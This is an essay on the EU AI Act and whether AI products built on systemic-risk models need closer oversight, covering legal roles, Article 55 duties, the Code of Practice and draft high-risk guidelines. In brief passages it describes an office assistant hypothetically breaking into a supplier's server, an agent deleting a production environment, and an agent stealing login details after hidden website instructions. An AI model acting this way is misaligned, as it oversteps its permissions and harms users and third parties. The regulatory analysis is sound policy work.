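# Should AI systems built on systemic-risk models face closer oversight?

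## The argument and the legal terms it uses

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. It has separate rules for AI models and for the products companies build with them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, must look for and reduce "systemic risk", which roughly means harm on the scale of a whole market or society. Companies that sell AI products face heavy duties mainly when they intend the product for a sensitive use, such as screening job applicants. A product intended for another use can therefore contain a systemic-risk model and still get little official attention. Some legal scholars consider this a gap in the law. Others think it makes more sense to deal with the risk once, in the model, than in each of the many products that use it.

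In a hypothetical case, a software company with twenty employees sells accountants an office assistant that reads email, opens files, sends replies and runs short programs. The company did not train its own model. To decide each next step, its software sends a request through an application programming interface (API) to a frontier model, which a large AI developer runs on its own machines, and then acts on the reply. One day an accountant asks for a missing invoice, and the assistant breaks into a supplier's server to get it. The legal question is what each party is responsible for.

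### Models, systems and roles

EU lawyers start from the difference between a model and a system. Recital 97 of the Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles) says that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own" until someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, draw the same distinction using a textbook machine-learning formula, in which a model is a function y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y the output and θ the set of numbers fixed by training. The rest of the office assistant belongs to the system: the mail connection, the passwords, the permission to run programs, and the loop that turns the model's reply into an action and feeds back the result. Engineers call this software scaffolding. Hacker and Holweg count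 even a retrieval component, which looks up documents and adds them to x, as part of the system, because it does not change θ.

The AI developer in the example is the model provider. The software company is the downstream provider, since it builds the model into a system and sells that system under its own name. The accountants are the deployer, the party that uses a system under its own authority. One firm can hold several roles. For example, a developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model owes the duties for both models and systems.

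*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains this division mostly by control and foreseeability. The developer controls the training and can foresee generic misuse, such as help with writing malware. The deployer controls who uses the tool, for which task, and whether a person checks the result. The software company stands between them and chooses which tools and permissions the model gets, which matters a good deal for the invoice.

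### Two tracks of duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and give downstream providers the information they need (Article 53). Providers have further duties if their model has systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the European Commission decides that it is equivalent to such a model.

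Capability is hard to measure, so the legislators added a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. According to *Recital 111* in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the Act, the count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, put the number of models above the threshold at about twenty-five.

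The Commission can also weigh a model's number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. In an answer about AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks in many steps), the Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can decide whether it designates a model. This fits a little awkwardly with the clear distinction between models and systems in Recital 97, because in products like the office assistant the tools come from the scaffolding.

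Under Article 55, the provider of a systemic-risk model must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. The Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises compliance centrally.

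The duties that apply to an AI system depend on its use. Article 6 classes a system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, as some medical devices are, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. In the second, the system's intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and biometrics. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal-news site, compares the high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and the systemic-risk model to a jet engine that can go into many machines.

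The provider of a high-risk AI system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and reach adequate accuracy and security. It must also run a quality-management system, put the AI system through a conformity assessment before sale, and monitor it afterwards. Deployers must follow the instructions, train and assign people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it proves dangerous. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules.

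*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) states that an agent's high-risk status depends on its "application domain, not its architecture". The office assistant is probably not high-risk if its maker limits it to correspondence and spreadsheets. The maker must still avoid the practices that Article 5 prohibits, support its staff's knowledge of AI, and meet the transparency rules of Article 50, for instance by telling people that they are talking to a machine. None of these duties requires anyone to consider, before the sale, whether the assistant might break into a server. The model's developer must consider cyber offence when assessing the model, but may know little about the permissions that a particular customer has granted.

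### What counts as systemic risk

Both sides rely on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it describes a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the chain of companies from the developer to the final user.

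"Specific to" is the difficult part. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, work through three ways to read it:

- As a category of danger. Help with cyberattacks would then drop out of the definition altogether, because older and weaker models give some of it too.
- As a level of danger. A risk is specific to the frontier if its probability multiplied by its severity is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones.
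- As any danger from abilities that frontier models possess, even if other models share them. Writing text would count, and so would large-scale discrimination or false statements.

The three scholars would like the law to be broader, but they conclude that "high-impact capabilities" refers to how capable a model is compared with others. Article 51 ties these capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough to qualify. Recital 110 also describes systemic risks as increasing with capability.

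On this reading, if an older model in the same scaffolding would have broken into the supplier's server about as often, the danger is not systemic in the Act's sense, though the break-in may still be a serious harm and the assistant a bad product. The danger can qualify if the frontier model makes such break-ins much more likely or much more damaging, provided that the danger is also significant and can spread at scale. Read strictly, then, the inheritance argument concerns only the extra danger that comes with a frontier model, and much of what can go wrong in an AI product lies outside it.

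The phrase "propagated at scale across the value chain" seems to support closer oversight of products. Hacker and colleagues read it as vertical spread, from the model into the services and applications that companies build with it. A model does no harm while it sits on a server with nothing connected to it. Carey bases his case on this point, arguing that models create the potential for systemic risk and that systems turn it into actual events.

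Yet Article 3(65) refers to the capabilities and reach of models. The office assistant may have three hundred customers, while the model behind it is used in thousands of products. Hacker and Holweg accept, much as Carey would, that systemic risks propagate through any downstream system, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that dealing with such risks once at the source is cheaper and more effective than doing so many times downstream. The definition cannot settle this disagreement because it describes a kind of risk and how far that risk can travel, but does not assign duties to anyone.

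### The inheritance argument

Written out in full, the case for closer oversight needs five premises:

1. The model carries systemic risk.
2. That risk passes into the system that contains the model.
3. Safeguards at the model leave part of the risk in place.
4. The existing rules for products miss such systems.
5. Closer oversight of the systems would reduce what remains, at an acceptable cost.

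This argument is a reconstruction. None of the scholars in this section defends all five premises, though several defend one or two, and Carey comes close to defending all five.

The claim that the model carries systemic risk comes from the legislators, at least for models that Article 51 covers. On Hacker and colleagues' reading, however, a model must actually exhibit systemic risk as well as have high-impact capabilities, and a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails might not exhibit it. If they are right, the quality of the developer's safeguards matters to the first premise as well as the third.

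Carey makes two claims of different strength about how risk passes from a model to a system. He first writes that any system that integrates a systemically risky model is "necessarily imbued" with the risk, and a little later that a system "may inherit and operationalise" it. The stronger claim covers every product built on a frontier model, however narrow, while the weaker one covers only products that leave the dangerous capabilities within someone's reach, so a regulator would have to find out which products those are. Much of the later dispute about cost depends on which claim is meant.

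Faroldi (2026) gives the fullest statement of the claim that upstream safeguards leave some risk in place, in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*. He took part in a working group on the Code of Practice, and he argues that the Code describes the dangers of autonomous agents correctly but relies on tools made for chatbots: cleaner training data, refusals, input and output filters, and staged API access. An agent can do harm through a sequence of steps that each look innocent, and a filter that examines one message at a time would pass every step. Faroldi argues from how such safeguards work in principle and does not measure how often they fail.

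Carey also argues that the product rules miss these systems. He calls this a regulatory blind spot because a product can count as minimal-risk and still bring about the systemic risk of its model. The size of the blind spot is unclear because, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), lawyers have not settled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status just by describing a purpose outside Annex III.

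The premise about cost has the least support, and Carey himself doubts it. He thinks duties on downstream providers could help contain the risk, but he warns that they might burden small companies disproportionately and divide risk management among too many parties. Faroldi asks for a separate method of risk assessment for agents, which is a form of closer oversight, but his reason is that agents act on their own, whichever model they contain.

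Hacker and Holweg raise a similar complication. They want model risks handled at the source, but they also call for more oversight of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, because interactions between agents create new risks there. These added risks may well justify closer oversight, but they aren't evidence that the system inherited risk from its model. The break-in at the supplier could have come from either kind of risk. The model may have been unusually good at finding a way in, or the software company may have given an ordinary model permissions that no accountant's assistant needs.

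### What closer oversight could mean

People who call for closer oversight can mean very different things by it, the lightest of which is registration. The software company would enter the assistant in a public database, so authorities would at least know that it exists and which model it uses. The AI Act already has something similar for a provider that concludes its system poses no significant risk despite being in an Annex III area. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act this summer, kept that database entry but shortened the form.

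An incident-reporting duty would go further by requiring the company to tell an authority about the break-in. The Act currently places that duty on providers of systemic-risk models, and will also place it on providers of high-risk systems once the high-risk rules apply. The developer in the example can see the requests and replies that pass through its API, but it may have no way to know who owned the server or whether the accountant had permission to use it.

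Before the sale, the company would carry out a system-level risk assessment, testing the assistant with its real tools and permissions and recording the results. Faroldi suggests two ways to measure the result. One is the expected gap between the agent's behaviour and that of an ideally behaved agent in the same setting. The other is the sum of the agent's possible rule violations, each weighted by its probability. He adds that both work only in a fairly closed environment. For an agent that can do almost anything, nobody can specify the ideal behaviour or estimate the probabilities.

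Supervision by a central body changes who checks the systems, and can be combined with any of the other measures. The AI Office would take over from national authorities. It already does this for many systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, but the twenty-person company does not belong to its model provider's group.

Full high-risk duties are the most demanding option, and include everything from the quality-management system to the conformity assessment. The premise about acceptable cost could easily be true of registration but not of these duties.

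### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The high-risk duties for Annex III uses would have begun a few days later, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for models stayed on schedule.

| Duties | Date of application |
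|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025; new bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including Article 55 | August 2025; the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026; generative systems on the market before then have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
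| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to Mondaq, the Commission can already fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maker of a recruitment tool, which is on the high-risk list, does not have to meet the full high-risk duties before December 2027, so imposing them on the office assistant today would treat it more strictly than a listed system.

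## A coding agent that falls outside the high-risk categories

Hacker and Holweg discuss a coding agent with far greater reach than the office assistant with the missing invoice, which has a few hundred customers. The agent writes, tests and installs security updates by itself on laptops and tablets around the world. The company that builds it, a downstream provider, combines a general-purpose model with scaffolding for generating and running code. Hacker and Holweg think the agent's freedom to act makes it riskier than the model alone. They also find that it fits none of the Act's high-risk categories.

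The agent could fail in at least two ways. It might write a faulty update and install it everywhere before anyone notices, or an attacker might take it over and use its access to spread malicious code. Similar failures have happened on a smaller scale. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment, the running version of a service, in December 2025. *Regulating AI Agents*, a longer paper they wrote with Noam Kolt, describes how hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal login details and code.

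### Which duties apply to the agent

An agent that updates ordinary laptops is neither a regulated product under Annex I nor a safety component of one. It does not become a medical device when it updates laptops in a hospital. Hacker and Holweg explain that the EU's Court of Justice classifies a product as a medical device based on the manufacturer's intended purpose. Germany's highest civil court does the same, as long as the stated purpose is clear and a non-medical use is plausible.

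Critical infrastructure is the sensitive use in Annex III closest to what this agent does. The builder intends the agent for personal computers, so this category does not apply either. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make it harder for a system sold for almost any purpose to stay outside Annex III, but this agent has a fairly specific purpose.

The agent can become high-risk if a customer changes its purpose. Suppose an electricity company uses it to update the computers that control its grid. Under Article 25, a company that gives a system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so the electricity company could take on the full set of provider duties for software it did not write. The Digital Omnibus tries to soften this by requiring the original builder to give the new provider technical documentation, tell it about the system's known limitations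 and failures, and allow access for testing. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the builder owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use, and careful builders will presumably do so. Hacker and Holweg add that EU negotiators dropped model providers from this article when they drafted the Act. Hacker and Holweg want model providers included again, since the electricity company cannot document training data that only the model provider has seen.

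The transparency rules of Article 50 barely apply to an agent that works in the background, because the duty to disclose AI applies only when people interact with the system directly. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an agent that makes bookings. It does not have to identify itself to an automated booking site or, in their view, even in an email to a restaurant, because the person who reads the email does not engage with the system in real time. Installing an update involves even less interaction with a person. The builder would have to disclose the AI if it added a help chat.

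The same article requires providers to mark synthetic text so that machines can recognise it. The European Commission counts code as text when it decides which models are general-purpose. If it read Article 50 the same way, the builder would have to mark its updates as machine-made. A laptop's owner would then know where an update came from, but not whether it works. The Commission also considers the Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents, but a tool for installing updates is unlikely to attempt either.

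That leaves Article 55, which addresses large-scale harm but binds the model's provider. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that may stem from the model's use, so its assessment covers products like the coding agent even though another company makes them. The agent's builder does not share this duty. As Hacker and Holweg read the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company does not significantly modify a model by connecting it to tools or writing instructions for it. The builder would normally have to retrain the model with about a third of the original training compute before it counted as a model provider.

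In April 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). This label changes very little for the coding agent. Hacker and Holweg call the difference between a general-purpose AI system and any other AI system largely theoretical, since the Act attaches its extra duties either to the model or to a high-risk purpose.

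A market surveillance authority can still evaluate an AI system that presents a risk and have it withdrawn. But the AI Act does not require the builder of the coding agent to register it, assess its risks before launch or report a failed update, so the authority might first hear of a problem when the laptops stop working.

### A person evaluator under the same rules

Hacker and Holweg compare the coding agent with a "person evaluator", an agent that assesses people and acts on the result. It could screen job applicants, select university students and sort patients by urgency, and they consider each of these uses high-risk under Annex III. A company that builds the agent for such uses must meet all the high-risk duties. If the company sells it as a general scoring module for no particular field, an employer that uses it on applicants becomes the provider instead.

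The law treats the two agents differently even though they may contain the same model, and the difference does not depend on how much damage they could do. The person evaluator comes under the strictest rules when a firm uses it to rank twenty applicants, while the coding agent stays outside them even though it can change the software on millions of computers. This is defensible, because someone who loses a job or a university place to a bad algorithm suffers a serious wrong, however few others share it, and because of the list in Annex III, somebody has considered that person beforehand. But the list does not cover everything that could go wrong on a large scale.

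Some of the high-risk duties would suit the coding agent fairly well. Article 15 requires robustness against faults and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt find this focus on faults too narrow for agents in general, because an agent can also fail by pursuing its goal in a way nobody intended. They add that accuracy means little where a task has no single right answer, such as dividing scarce housing assistance. A security update is easier to judge because it either closes the hole or doesn't, and a careful builder can install it on a few hundred machines first and keep the old version ready.

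Human oversight would be harder to arrange because an agent working on many machines at once may act faster than anyone can follow. Hacker and Holweg also doubt that an autonomous agent can sensibly log every step of its decisions, given the storage and energy this would take.

### The case for regulating base agents

Since neither set of rules covers the coding agent, Hacker and Holweg ask whether the Act needs a new category for "base agents". These are agents so general and so widely reused that other companies build on them, much as they build on models. Another of their examples is an orchestration agent, which divides a task among specialised agents, supervises them and reports back to the user. A mistake by the orchestration agent can spread to all the agents it supervises.

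Under the proposed regime, the company that assembles a base agent would become the provider of a "GPAI agent" (general-purpose AI agent). It would owe duties like those in Articles 53 and 55, adapted to agents, so it would have to consider whether the agent uses its tools safely, where its autonomy ends, and how an error in one step affects later steps.

They consider efficiency the most important reason. If a thousand companies build on the same agent, one assessment by its maker costs less than a thousand separate ones and benefits every company.

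They also argue that scaffolding can add risk. Scaffolding determines which tools the model can access, what it remembers, how it plans and how much it may do without asking. They draw here on Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet, who analysed the Act's treatment of agents for The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, in June 2025. The worry is that the law covers the model but not the scaffolding that turns it into an autonomous agent.

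In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk given two months before that analysis appeared, Staes-Polet (2025) presented a scheme that matches measures for governing agents to articles of the Act. The measures tied to the high-risk rules do not apply to the coding agent.

Another reason is that an agent may contain a model without systemic risk. The model's training may have used less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or even less than the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission treats as an indication that a model is general-purpose. With good tools and wide distribution, such an agent might be as dangerous as one built on a systemic-risk model. Hacker and Holweg expect this gap to widen as smaller models improve.

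Finally, some uses appear on no high-risk list. Their example of this is the coding agent itself.

This case supports the inheritance argument less than one might expect. The efficiency reason depends on how many companies reuse the agent, and would hold even if its model were ordinary. The reason about smaller models counts against using the model's status as the trigger. Two companies could sell the same update agent with the same access to ten million laptops, one built on a systemic-risk model and the other on a small model specialised in code. A faulty update from either could break the same laptops, and the small model may well write more faulty updates. If using a systemic-risk model triggered closer oversight, only the first company would face it, and that company could avoid it by switching models.

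Many agents would also be hard to classify. Hacker and Holweg describe systems that save money by sending difficult steps to a large model and routine ones to smaller models. Such an agent uses a systemic-risk model for only some of its work, and the share may change from day to day.

Of the four reasons, the one about scaffolding is closest to inheritance, since tools turn the model's capabilities into the agent's actions. The resulting danger comes partly from the model and partly from the tools, and measuring each share would require changing one while keeping the other fixed. The remaining reason, that some uses aren't on any list, is the fourth premise of the inheritance argument. The coding agent supports it directly because it shows a gap in the product rules, wherever the risk comes from.

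### Handling the risk at the source

Hacker and Holweg think the weightiest objection to their own proposal is that the core of the risk usually originates in the model, where the Act already regulates it. An agent typically creates no fundamentally new capabilities and only uses those of its model. They say the same of orchestration agents, since they think Article 55 requires model providers to foresee and reduce the risk from these agents' influence over other agents. On this view, a separate assessment of the agent would repeat work already done.

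For some dangers this seems right. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, people might misuse that ability through any product built on it, and the model provider is best placed to train the model to refuse. A thousand builders testing for the same ability would mostly repeat one another's work, with less expertise than the provider.

The leading reasons for and against a new regime rest on the same principle, that a shared risk is best dealt with once, where it arises. They differ on where that is. The coding agent's ability to find flaws in software comes from the model, but its permission to install code on ten million laptops arises in the agent itself. The model provider does not grant that permission, may not know of it, and can hardly revoke it without cutting the builder off altogether.

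Hacker and Holweg's own policy recommendations make the objection harder to accept. There they write that testing a model on its own cannot fully show how a whole system behaves in the field, and that an agent's risks depend more on its use and surroundings than on the model's architecture. They conclude that the Act's approach to frontier models is "not directly applicable to agentic AI". If so, it is hard to see how the model provider's assessment could cover the agent. The two positions are consistent if the "core of the risk" means dangerous abilities and the recommendations concern ordinary failures, but Hacker and Holweg do not make that distinction.

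As a fallback, they suggest that a builder that adds significant new risks might itself become a model provider, by analogy with Article 25, even without retraining the model on the scale the guidelines mention. They admit that this will remain unclear until the Court of Justice rules. One can equally argue that the system introduces the new risk, so the rules for models do not cover it.

Other EU laws cover some of what is left. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists several that bind an agent's provider at the same time as the AI Act. For security, Hacker and Holweg rely mainly on the Cyber Resilience Act and the NIS 2 Directive. The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, which can include software agents. NIS 2 sets security and incident-reporting rules for organisations that the EU considers essential or important. The Cyber Resilience Act looks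 like the better fit for a tool that updates laptops, but its main duties apply only from 11 December 2027. Liability law, including the revised Product Liability Directive, can compensate people after harm has happened.

Hacker and Holweg also mention the cost to small companies that build on other firms' models. They add that a new category seems politically unlikely at present, but reasonably say that this is no argument against its merits.

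They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform. They consider the idea of a general-purpose base agent, largely independent of its model, more theoretical than empirically grounded so far. They expect the case for a new category to grow stronger as agents gain lasting memory, combine several models and act directly on the world. They want the Act's scheduled review to return to the question and, in the meantime, the Commission's guidelines and the technical standards to address agents explicitly.

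This is a reasonable verdict on the new category, but the coding agent raises the simpler question of whether someone should check it before it starts updating the world's laptops. The answer does not depend on whether the agent is independent of its model. Hacker and Holweg themselves say that neither the rules for systems nor the rules for models adequately capture its risks. Yet all three of their proposals for amending the AI Act concern high-risk uses, so none would change how the Act treats the coding agent. They propose a fixed protocol for human oversight of autonomous agents in high-risk settings, clearer rules for customers who redirect a system to a high-risk use, and a duty on model providers to help those customers comply.

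### What the model provider cannot foresee

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt respond more directly to the idea of handling risk at the source. Some risks appear only when a model is used in a particular agent, with particular tools, in a particular setting, and the model provider cannot fully anticipate them. They conclude that risk management has to extend beyond the model and continue while the agent is in use.

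Their main illustration is a vending machine. The AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, where Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the shop did much better. When the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

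The vending machine trials involved trivial sums and a task very different from a security update, but they were close to the best case for foreseeing problems. The company that made the model also ran the trials and had already seen the shop fail once, yet a new group of customers still found ways to exploit the agent. A model provider that has never seen the update agent is less able to foresee its failures. The agent's builder could also miss some, since an update that works on its test machines may fail on an old combination of hardware and software that nobody tried. The example therefore supports monitoring agents after release and reporting failures at least as much as it supports another test before launch.

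The three would keep some safeguards upstream. They think preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content is more reliable when done in the model itself than when every builder has to add overlapping safeguards. They also think model providers have much more leverage over deliberate misuse, because providers decide when to release a new capability and who gets access to it. The objection about the source is right about these risks, but it doesn't hold for permissions, tools and surroundings.

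The model provider is supposed to supply some of the knowledge the builder lacks. Under Article 53, its information must give a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt consider this duty too vague. A provider might report strong results on many tasks and add a few general warnings, and the builder would have few ways to demand more. If the builder wants to know how often the model writes updates that break five-year-old laptops, it will probably have to find out for itself, which the AI Act does not oblige it to do.

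### What the Code of Practice already requires

According to *Regulating AI Agents*, model providers that follow the Code of Practice must test a model in ways that bring out its abilities in practice, including inside larger systems with tools or scaffolding. A provider might, for example, give the model a long task such as handling customer requests, change the conditions along the way, and watch whether it starts to do things nobody asked for. Providers must also consider the systems into which others can reasonably be expected to build the model, and sources of risk that matter especially for agents, such as a model that goes on learning after release or colludes with other AI systems.

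The provider uses these tests to help decide whether to release the model. It also models possible scenarios, estimates the harm, brings in independent evaluators, and collects incident reports and user feedback once the model is in use. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what it may have missed. If the risk is too high, it must restrict the model or hold it back until better safeguards are in place. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt call this a comparatively comprehensive framework for finding unexpected failures in agents.

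The Code weakens the claim that model providers assess a model without considering the products built on it. A provider that follows the Code should discover whether the frontier model inside the coding agent could write a self-spreading virus when given the right tools. Cyber offence is one of the Code's four specified risks, so the tests should cover dangers such as an attacker taking over the agent.

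The faulty update is less clearly a systemic risk. It isn't an attack, and it is a loss of control only if the agent has slipped out of effective human oversight. The Code also requires providers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, but these must meet the Act's definition, which includes the condition that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Faulty code may not meet that condition, because older models write it too, and probably more of it. One could argue that the frontier model's ability still creates the danger, because people trust it to update millions of computers by itself and wouldn't let an older model do so. That reading is plausible, but a provider could reasonably reject it and leave broken laptops out of its assessment.

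The provider also has to guess what the product will be. It can test a model with a typical set of coding tools, but it can hardly test with the exact permissions an unknown builder will set, or check whether that builder tries an update on a few machines before sending it to all of them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out that a provider can limit or delay access to a model, but that doing so doesn't influence how a customer later builds the model into an agent.

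The Code is also vaguer about safeguards than about tests. It mentions measures for agents, such as ways to identify them and tools to monitor incidents, but makes none of them compulsory. Providers choose the measures they consider appropriate and justify their choice. The Code does not discuss model-level emergency stops. When the three wrote, 24 providers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused. A provider that has not signed must still meet the duties in Article 55, but can propose its own way of doing so.

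How much of the gap the Code closes therefore depends on who builds the coding agent. A developer that sells its own agent can run the Code's tests on the product it ships, with its real tools, and can change the model or the scaffolding if something goes wrong. The Code closes much of the gap in that case, although the developer may still leave ordinary failures out. When a separate company builds the agent, the Code covers what the model could do with typical tools, but the AI Act requires no one to test how this particular agent delivers its updates. The builder is the obvious one to run that test, and it would have just as much reason to do so with a model below the systemic-risk threshold.

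## The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on general-purpose systems

The coding agent falls outside the high-risk rules partly because its builder sells it for one narrow job. In May 2026 the European Commission proposed treating an assistant sold for almost any job as high-risk unless its provider rules out the sensitive uses. If that reading holds, many chatbots and office assistants could come under the strictest product rules without anyone having to show that they inherited a risk from the models they are built on.

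### The test in the draft

High-risk status under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in its own instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect. Because providers write the descriptions, they have a good deal of influence over how the law classifies their products.

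Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would reduce this influence for general-purpose systems. If the provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable across contexts and functions, and do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases" and the system counts as high-risk. The Commission adds that this will happen in particular where the system's capabilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

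The relevant materials include contracts, terms of service and usage policies. A provider cannot rely on a clause that excludes high-risk uses if its examples or product positioning promote them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the documents. The provider applies the test to its own product, and the market surveillance authority can check the result.

The guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also still a draft, so paragraph 12 may change. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, and thinks a company that departs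 from it will need to document its reasons.

Law firms have mostly told their clients to take the draft seriously. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) counts more than 130 pages of examples and concludes that the Commission wants to apply the high-risk rules broadly. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists agentic platforms and APIs to language models among the products that need consistent exclusions. The APIs are a doubtful example because an API may give access to a model alone, and the guidelines apply only to systems.

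### One assistant, three sets of terms

Suppose the twenty-person software company from the invoice example stops selling only to accountants and offers its assistant to every kind of office. The assistant and the frontier model behind it stay the same. Some of the new customers have HR departments, whose staff could ask the assistant to rank job applicants, which is an Annex III use.

If the company's terms don't mention high-risk uses, the assistant meets both conditions. The brochure advertises it for all office paperwork, and no document limits that claim. Ranking applicants is feasible because the assistant can open a folder of CVs and compare them, and foreseeable because HR departments have such folders. Under the draft, the assistant is high-risk even if no customer ever uses it for hiring. The same reasoning would cover grading students or judging whether someone can repay a loan.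 From December 2027, the company would have to manage the risks of uses it never had in mind.

A provider could try to rely on an exception in Article 6(3). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a provider can classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for an assessment. But a provider can't easily claim that an assistant does only preparatory work if it will summarise CVs for one customer and rank them for the next.

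Suppose the company adds one sentence to its terms of service barring customers from using the assistant for high-risk purposes. Under the draft, that sentence would not help the company if its website also shows an HR manager sorting applications with the assistant. The outcome is less certain if the website never mentions hiring. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, a bare disclaimer fails where the materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The Commission, in narrower wording, rejects the disclaimer where the provider's overall presentation "effectively provides for or promotes such uses", and a brochure about paperwork in general arguably does neither. But one sentence in one document is hardly coherent across all materials, and "high-risk purposes" is not very concrete to an office manager who has never read Annex III. The company could therefore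 defend its disclaimer, but would probably lose.

A more careful company would name the excluded uses in the contract, the brochure, the instructions and the technical documentation. It would reserve the right to close the accounts of customers who ignore these exclusions, and would set up the assistant to refuse requests to rank job candidates. This should keep the assistant out of the high-risk category. The draft does not require the refusals, since paragraph 12 covers what the provider writes and does not mention technical limits, but they help by making the excluded uses less feasible. They will sometimes fail, for instance when someone removes the words "CV" and "applicant" and asks which of five people has the most impressive career.

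Such exclusions do not change the assistant's access to email, files and programs. However carefully a company writes them, its assistant can still break into a supplier's server, as it could under terms without exclusions.

### Can a general purpose be a high-risk purpose?

On the role of intended purpose, *Regulating AI Agents* cites a 2025 German article by Rolf Schwartmann and Kai Zenner on general-purpose applications along the value chain. Under the reading opposed to the Commission's, a general purpose alone cannot make a system high-risk. Hacker and Holweg follow this reading when they treat the employer, not the seller of the general scoring module, as the provider of the high-risk person evaluator.

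The main argument comes from Article 25(1)(c), under which someone becomes a provider if they change the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk" so that it becomes high-risk. The clause expressly includes general-purpose systems, so the legislators must have thought that a company could sell such a system without its being high-risk, and that a customer who put it to a high-risk use would be changing its purpose. If a general purpose already included hiring, an employer that used the system for hiring would be using it as intended, and the clause would not apply.

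The definition of intended purpose also supports this side. It refers to the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies, and a provider that doesn't mention any has specified none. Foreseeability is part of the definition of misuse, so a provider does not intend its system to be used for hiring merely because it could have foreseen that use.

Another argument comes from the Digital Omnibus, in which the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if producing such images is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design or capabilities make them "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. If an intended purpose already included every foreseeable use that the provider had failed to exclude, the legislators would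 have had much less need for the second condition.

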